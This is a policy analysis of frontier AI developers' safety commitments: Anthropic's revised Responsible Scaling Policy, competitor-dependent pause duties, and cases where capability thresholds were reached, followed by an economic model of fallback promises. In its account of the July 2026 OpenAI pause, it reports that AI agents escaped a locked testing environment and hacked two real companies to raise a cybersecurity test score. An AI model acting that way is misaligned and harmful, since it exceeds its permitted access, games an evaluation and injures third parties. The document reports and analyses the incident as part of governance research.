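Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes the general promise to pause. Instead, it has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another of what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

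The two lists can differ greatly. One example is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon with effects that might rival those of COVID-19. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal it. This would probably require security at the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, a think tank. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It designed the ASL-3 security standard to protect against criminals and terrorists, but not against states that specifically target the company.

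In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, though it weakened its commitment to build stronger ones later. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its own list. The list therefore sets out main duties with no stated fallback.

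#### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap to keep up the pressure that the old promise was supposed to create. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. They include finding more ways to break its safeguards than outside hackers find through its reward programme, and keeping central records of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic may change the goals, but it "will strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it failed to reach it.

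Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, are the more substantial addition. They must assess all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. In each report, Anthropic must say whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in its industry-wide recommendations, whether it meets the matching standards, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards on similar grounds without this approval.

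Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. This is also a fallback obligation, since if Anthropic doesn't publish enough for outsiders to check, it must let an independent expert see nearly everything and comment in public. It's well designed, because someone outside the company can examine the reasoning either way. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to approve them and to demand a review in other cases. But the reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved, so a review may well arrive after the decision it concerns.

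Anthropic has also narrowed access to the full reports inside the company. In version 3.0, it promised them to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

### Appendix A: promises that depend on competitors

An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of Anthropic's duty to pause. Its three rows have not changed since version 3.0.

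| Situation | Condition | Evidence needed | Duty | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or soon will have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can tell | Yes, as needed, until it can do so |
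| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Under the first row, Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty begins, but the duty ends if Anthropic simply stops believing it has the lead. The third row is the easiest to trigger and will probably matter most often, because a single competitor with a good idea is enough. It's also the only row that doesn't require a delay.

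A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test fails if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. A model that could help design a new pandemic weapon but could not transform AI research would meet neither test, so neither row that requires a delay would apply to it. The old policy tied a possible pause directly to such weapons.

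Even for highly capable models, no row requires a delay in several quite ordinary situations:

- Anthropic and a competitor both have such a model, and the competitor's safeguards are weak. If there are four competitors and three are careful, the fourth still releases Anthropic from the duty to delay in the second row.
- Anthropic can't tell how good its competitors' safeguards are.
- Anthropic thinks it is probably ahead but lacks clear evidence.
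- A competitor has such a model and Anthropic doesn't expect to have one soon.

The gap in the second and third cases is wide because developers keep much about their security and unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a row applies and will then have to use its best judgment.

In April 2026, version 3.1 added a sentence saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's log, this only clarified a freedom the company already had under version 3.0. That is right, and the sentence adds little, since Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still have done what it said.

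### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic defends the rewrite as the answer to a collective action problem, a situation in which each party would accept a burden if the others did, but none wants to accept it alone. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the rest carry on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

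Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives three reasons why the problem had become pressing. First, test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

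To test the argument, suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. For the pause to do no good, it would have to raise the risk from each of the other four developers from 2% to about 2.5%.

That could happen if the others hurried to win the paused company's customers, or suffered from the loss of its safety research. But an increase of a quarter at every other developer is a lot to expect from a pause of a few months, and the policy contains no estimate of the effect. The invented numbers also apply only if the risks are independent. Misuse risks often aren't, because a terrorist who can already use one unguarded model gains little from a second. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for misuse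 than for models that escape their developers' control, where every additional model is a new source of danger.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thought that protecting models against attacks by states could require pausing for years, and that the company might reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Anthropic would probably lose its place among the leading developers during a pause that long. This is a serious argument against an open-ended promise, but it doesn't rule out a limited one, such as a promise to stop for up to three months and publish the evidence before deciding whether to go on.

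The collective action problem can't by itself explain why Anthropic needed a new policy, because the 2024 footnote already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was reckless. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors fell short. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

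The old and new policies might lead to similar results if Anthropic had perfect information, but they differ when information is poor because they have different defaults for unclear cases. The old policy required Anthropic to keep its strong safeguards, and to pause if they weren't ready, unless it could identify a reckless competitor. The new one allows it to proceed unless it can establish that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful, and Anthropic says it will often be unable to establish either.

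### Did Anthropic break its word?

Many critics had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding. One reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and had invited outsiders to hold it to account. Others said that people had chosen where to work partly because of the promise. The documents give this reading considerable support. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exception for reckless competitors in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that it had made a binding promise and failed to correct that impression.

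The timing also looks bad. Anthropic wrote openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and so before keeping the promise could become a burden. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic recorded in its log that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the company's duty to make a case that it had reduced the danger from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level.

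Crossing the threshold would not automatically have meant a pause. The old policy required that case and ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and the company was already publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. But the episode fits the critics' larger complaint that a company's promise describes only its current intentions if the company can rewrite it at will.

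Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism, writing that Anthropic was responsible for how easy it had been to get the impression that it was binding itself. But Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a core goal of such policies. They were meant to make developers work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal had included an escape clause in case other developers rushed ahead. Anthropic could always revise its policy, so Karnofsky wanted people to judge a revision by whether it was an improvement.

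This is a good defence of the idea behind the policies but a weaker defence of Anthropic's own text. The 2023 version had a much narrower escape clause than METR had proposed, and in it Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental updates. A close reader in 2023 had little reason to think the pause itself was provisional.

#### An honest promise or a strong one

Another defence of dropping the promise is that a modest promise is better than one nobody will keep. Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

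They are probably right about the second option. A promise that everyone inside a company expects to get out of is likely to corrupt the company's risk assessments, and it misleads outsiders who rely on it. But the comparison with the first option depends on the collective action argument. The fact that Anthropic wouldn't have paused is a reason for it to say so, but doesn't show that pausing would have been a mistake.

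Anthropic also replies that openness has already proved useful. It found that a May 2025 report on its safeguards, a forerunner of the Risk Reports, helped both its staff and the public understand the risks. It had also built better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, because of the old policy. Anthropic takes this as a sign that public goals can drive progress without being binding.

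The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic built the classifiers to meet a standard that it described as a *requirement*, so their success doesn't show that optional goals would have worked as well. Karnofsky responds that the motive was to avoid embarrassment. In his view, a company will try hard to meet a standard it has publicly linked to safety, even if the commitment isn't absolute, as long as the standard is achievable. The urgency disappeared when Anthropic's staff turned to the next level, whose standard wasn't achievable.

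By April 2026, the new goals had produced little evidence either way. Anthropic announced that month that it had achieved two of them, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve its safeguards. It could achieve the first just by starting the projects and the second just by writing the report. The goals that replaced the first one are about the projects' progress, so they should be more informative.

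Williams and Freund say they first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, more than a report in which it admits high risk but justifies a release. Karnofsky doubted this because, if the evidence were ambiguous, a pause by Anthropic alone might look like crying wolf. Williams and Freund worry less about losing the promise than other critics do, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

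They also object, on more practical grounds, that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If it believes that only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation. They say it could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. In their view, whether the rewrite is good overall depends partly on Anthropic's competitors, several of which modelled their own frameworks on the RSP. They hope these companies will copy the Risk Reports, but fear that some will copy only the weaker commitments.

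## What have developers done when a trigger was reached?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that reached a capability threshold or came too close for the company to rule it out. Their responses are the most direct evidence on whether their promises work, but that evidence is limited because there are only about ten cases and the developers supplied most of the facts.

### Safeguards ready on the day

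Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though it hadn't established this. Since October 2024, its policy had required it to treat such uncertainty as if the model had crossed the threshold. The policy therefore required the safeguards, and no fallback was due because Anthropic had them ready.

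In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that sends suspicious chats to a stronger model for review, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. Its engineers therefore had at least seven months to build towards a known standard, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to achieve. Anthropic made the standard slightly easier to meet eight days before the launch by narrowing its security requirements.

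The safeguards also had a gap, because the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 2024 plans allowed looser safeguards for partners Anthropic had vetted, so exempting contractors might be defensible if it was deliberate. If it was an oversight, Anthropic failed in its main duty for eleven months, and the old policy's fallback could not have helped, because it depended on someone at Anthropic finding that the safeguards fell short. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it that August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which counts in favour of the reporting duty that replaced the promise to pause.

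In July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI's framework required sufficient safeguards before release, and the company released the system with the safeguards for that rating, which it judged sufficient.

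Both companies acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof, which was to their credit. But neither had to give up a release, so these cases don't show whether either would have accepted a long delay.

### Restraint that no text required

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

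This looks very much like the fallback at OpenAI's High level, a narrower release until better safeguards are ready. But the duties to delay in Anthropic's policy depended on automated AI research and on competitors, not hacking, so its managers restricted the model by choice. A critic could fairly say that they could have chosen otherwise, and a defender could fairly say that the policy's omission of hacking did no harm here.

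OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after an accident. Its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. CEO Sam Altman said the incident had forced the pause and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported.

The *Preparedness Framework* explicitly requires OpenAI to halt development only for Critical models, and OpenAI reported its first evidence of a possible Critical model four weeks after disclosing the breach. So the pause was the managers' reaction to the breach. The breach also exposed a weakness in using tests as triggers, which is that a test can itself lead to harm. The agents attacked real companies during a test that OpenAI was running to learn how dangerous they were.

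### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best test so far of an explicit duty to halt. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that the model might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack capability, it paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

By mid-November, less than three months after the first Critical rating, OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical.

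OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the rating, then tightened its security and resumed the work it could protect. On a favourable reading, the framework worked as intended without delaying the company by a year, if the new safeguards are good.

The less favourable reading of the same events is that OpenAI carried out a fallback, but probably the narrowest one that the undefined phrase "further development" allows. OpenAI chose which activities to stop, wrote the standard for restarting them, and judged for itself that it had met that standard, having already announced that it would rewrite the framework.

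### A threshold inside the margin of error

The longest argument over whether a trigger has been reached has been about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold matters because, since February 2026, Anthropic's only written duties to delay apply to models that have crossed it or soon will.

The threshold is met if a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or if the pace of AI progress doubles. Nobody involved thinks a model could replace the staff yet, so the argument is about the pace of progress.

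In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall pace of capabilities and not in the productivity of its researchers. The choice makes a big difference to when the trigger goes off, as the arithmetic in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes clear. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. The argument goes as follows:

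1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each.
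3. With the supply of computing power unchanged, AI would therefore have to multiply researchers' labour by between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra thinks the multiple needed today is higher still, maybe 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

Under the same assumptions, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, methods would improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, and overall capabilities would advance only 20 to 30% faster. Anthropic's earlier wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, fits its chosen meaning of doubled progress, so this looks like an honest clarification. But a reader who took the wording to mean doubled productivity would have expected the trigger much sooner.

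#### How close was it?

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined the unredacted version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations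 still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR also published a broader study, for which it had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. It accepts no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

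A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so the data could support a finding that Anthropic is well short of it (at 1.3) or far past it (at 3). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't narrow the range themselves. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That danger is real, but the reason is also convenient for Anthropic, which has to decide whether its own trigger has been reached.

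#### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic settled the question in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner followed the wording through three versions of its prospectus:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On November 2, it added that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in the past. This amended version also contained the warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
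- On November 10, five days after METR's reports came out, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

A day before the last of these, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and judged that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it observes. This rule is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it, so a safeguard triggered only by the benchmark would come late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic didn't name the models it had in mind or say when it expected them.

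According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, the Financial Times reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. "Activated" may overstate what had happened, since Anthropic said in the prospectus only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

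Under the policy's appendix on competitors, a delay requires both reaching the threshold and evidence about Anthropic's lead or its competitors' safeguards. The finding of November 10 does not settle the second condition.

Anthropic's own safety plans did not depend on competitors, and it completed at least one of them early. It had given itself until January 2027 to match or beat outside hackers at breaking its chemical and biological weapons filters, and had expressed only moderate confidence that it would. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on October 6 with an automated system, which it had compared with the hackers' findings from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the goal posed a real research problem, so meeting it is better evidence that voluntary goals work than the two goals Anthropic had completed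 by April.

### The delay of November 30, 2026

Three weeks after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic slowed down. On November 30, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

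This resembles the sequence that the first scaling policies imagined, in which a developer crosses a threshold and then delays. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral, and presented them as a first move towards following rules that Amodei wanted Congress to pass. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is also a conditional pause, but only Anthropic's leaders can observe its trigger.

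The delay would have been hard to predict from Anthropic's documents. A month earlier, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a board member defended more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The November delay is some evidence for that defence, because Anthropic held back without being bound to. However, the 2023 promise would have kept training paused until the safeguards were in place, whereas the new delay has a minimum length but no published standard that Anthropic must meet before training begins.

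#### How much time did it buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reported this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thought it slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's research did not stop. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, which will presumably make the next model better when training begins.

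The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to the process that is speeding up. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommended as a law, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement to a model, and Lifland stressed that the uncertainty was high.

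| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates measure only when the next model arrives, and Anthropic had other aims. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it prevents the theft of that model, even if the model arrives only three days later. The estimates are a stronger argument against assuming that an announced pause delays development by its full length than against pausing at all. A fallback that stops one training run while research continues may be only a small burden on the developer, and for the same reason it may give the public very little extra time.

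### Late reports and missed deadlines

Developers have also missed simpler commitments with fixed deadlines. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the May deadline and published the framework in August. The commitment didn't depend on a model reaching a threshold or on any difficult measurement, so xAI seems clearly to have missed it, though a late document is far less serious than an unsafe model.

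Google's case is more open to dispute. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety report on the model until about three weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping its public promises. The dispute is about what counts as a release. Labeling a model "experimental" doesn't reduce the risk if thousands of people can use it, so the critics seem to have the better argument.

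Anthropic has been more open about its lapses. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it reported other problems besides the test that was three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed the tests to give the safety margin the policy specified. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Even so, weak tests are more worrying than late ones, because a test that underestimates a model can keep every later duty from taking effect.

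In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on a wider set of promises, the eight commitments they had made to the US government. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and marked the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

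A company with excellent security that it never describes would get no marks under this method. The marks are therefore a poor guide to how safe the weights are, and a better guide to how often outsiders can verify that a company has kept a voluntary promise. They couldn't do so for about half of what the study looked for. The commitments were also mostly unconditional, so the study doesn't measure what companies do when a fallback obligation is triggered.

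### What so few cases can show

The table sorts the main cases by outcome. "Text" means the developer did what its written promise called for, and "discretion" means its managers chose the action.

| Date | Case | What brought it about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Discretion | Trigger disputed: was it a release? |
| May 2025 | xAI's revised framework | Discretion | Duty ignored for three months |
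| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Text | Safeguards ready in time, with a gap for contractors |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's first High rating in biology | Text, applied as a precaution | Safeguards ready in time |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its threshold for automating entry-level research | Discretion | Threshold redefined |
| April 2026 | Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Discretion | Fallback performed, though none was owed |
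| July 2026 | OpenAI pauses training after the breach | Discretion | Fallback performed, though no Critical rating required it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Both | Fallback performed, on a narrow reading |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's research threshold | Text for the finding; the duty to delay unsettled | Trigger disputed, then met by forecast |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Discretion | Fallback performed, though Anthropic called it voluntary |

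Written commitments seem to have had the most effect before a threshold was reached, by getting developers to build safeguards. Once a delay was in question, managers' discretion mattered more than the written commitments. An explicit duty to halt clearly applied in only one case, Astra, and OpenAI interpreted it narrowly. We can't conclude much from one case, because a company that would ignore such a duty half the time would still have a 50% chance of complying the first time.

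The cases also aren't a fair sample, because outsiders learn about pauses and findings only when companies disclose them. They wouldn't see a developer make a test slightly easier, or rate a model just below a threshold to avoid the expense of a higher rating. If this happens, the known cases make developers' conduct look better than it is.

Motives are also hard to separate. The Next Web reported that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. A company might shelve a model because it is dangerous or because it costs too much to run, and the public would see the same thing either way. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing,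 but added that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. To learn whether a written fallback changes what a company does, one would want cases in which it required a delay that managers plainly did not want, and none of these cases clearly fits that description.

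## When does a fallback make the main duty more likely to be met?

There are too few AI cases to tell whether a fallback makes a company more likely to build its safeguards, but a simple model can show what the answer depends on.

### A firm with three options

Suppose a firm has promised to do X, which would cost it c. If it ignores the promise, it has a probability q of being held to account and losing s, perhaps through a fine, lost customers or resignations. Its expected loss from ignoring the promise is q × s. Detection and punishment are also central to the economic theory of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) survey in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. A fallback lets the firm do Y instead, at cost f. The firm picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

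If f is less than q × s, adding Y changes the behaviour of two groups. Firms for which X costs more than q × s used to ignore the promise, and now they do Y. Firms for which X costs more than f but less than q × s used to do X, and now they do Y instead. The public gains from the change in the first group, but loses from the change in the second if Y protects it less than X does.

Imagine 100 firms whose costs of doing X are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Let q × s be 60 and f be 40. Without the fallback, 60 firms do X and 40 do nothing. With it, 40 firms do X and 60 do Y. Those 60 include 20 that would have done X without the fallback and 40 that would have done nothing.

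If the fallback Y gives a fraction v of the protection that the main duty X gives, adding Y changes total protection from 60 to 40 + 60v, so it helps only if v is above one third. An embarrassing public apology, for example, might cost a firm 40 and protect nobody. Adding it as a fallback would cut the public's protection by a third, even though every firm would do one of the two things it promised.

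The table repeats the calculation for other values of f, with q × s still at 60.

| Cost of the fallback | Firms doing X | Firms doing Y | Firms doing neither | The fallback helps if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 60 | 0 | 40 | – |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 55 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 90 | 60 | 0 | 40 | No effect |

The best fallback in this model costs slightly less than ignoring the promise. Firms that would otherwise ignore the promise then choose the fallback, and few compliant firms switch to it. But the fallback's cost is hard to set because nobody knows exactly what ignoring the promise costs (q × s). If q × s were 50, no firm would choose a fallback that cost 55.

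The model also assumes that a firm that does Y owes nothing more, which is the free-choice reading of the promise. On the ranked reading, the firm must still answer for not doing X. Suppose this costs it another 15 in criticism and continuing work. A fallback of 40 then costs the firm 55 in total, and 55 firms do X instead of 40. So insisting that the main duty survives has a practical effect, provided the total stays below 60.

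A fallback that costs more than 60 changes nothing by itself, since a firm that won't do X would rather ignore the whole promise. It can still help if naming it raises q, the chance of being caught. Outsiders can't easily tell whether safeguards are "sufficient", but they may be able to tell whether a company has stopped a training run, so a company that does neither is easier to catch. If a fallback costing 90 raised q × s from 60 to 80, 80 firms would do X, 20 more than without the fallback, and the remaining 20 would do neither X nor the fallback.

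### What the model implies about a pause

In theory, a pause is close to an ideal fallback. It costs a leading developer more than most safeguards do, so few companies would pause rather than build the safeguards. A pause that does happen also protects the public well from misuse, as long as nobody steals the model. If a pause cost 90 and a regulator could reliably impose a loss of 200 on any firm that neither built its safeguards nor paused, 90 of the 100 firms would build their safeguards and the other 10 would pause.

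Under a voluntary framework, though, the company that would have to pause also decides whether it must. It can find that its model hasn't reached the threshold, judge that mediocre safeguards are good enough, or amend the promise. Outsiders may never see the evidence, so q may be small. If q × s is only 20, 20 firms build safeguards, 80 do nothing, and nobody pauses. The pause could be twice as costly without changing any of these numbers.

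This resembles Karnofsky's account of Anthropic, whose staff worked hard on a standard they could reach but lost urgency when the next one looked unachievable. In the model's terms, a modest q × s was enough to get less demanding safeguards built, but not enough to make the company choose between very demanding ones and a pause.

The model leaves out people who want to do the right thing. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026 although it had no obligation to, and a firm that only compared penalties would not have done so. Managers who care about safety will build more than the model predicts, which is a reason to trust them but doesn't show that the fallback works.

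### Promises that look different when they fall due

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Parents who threaten to cancel a holiday if the children misbehave have this problem, because cancelling it would punish the parents too.

Suppose that in January a company promises to finish a safeguard by December or pause for six months. Building the safeguard costs 50 and the pause would cost 90. If the managers expect that missing the deadline would force them to pause, they will build the safeguard. But if they haven't built it by December, and the embarrassment of rewriting the promise would be only as bad as losing 20, they will rewrite the promise instead of pausing. If they foresee this in January, they will compare 50 with 20 and have no reason to start building, so the threat of a pause will fail long before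 the pause is due.

A milder fallback doesn't solve this. The company would carry out one that cost 15, but it would also choose that fallback over building the safeguard. However severe the pause is, it can't put more pressure on the company than the cost of abandoning the promise.

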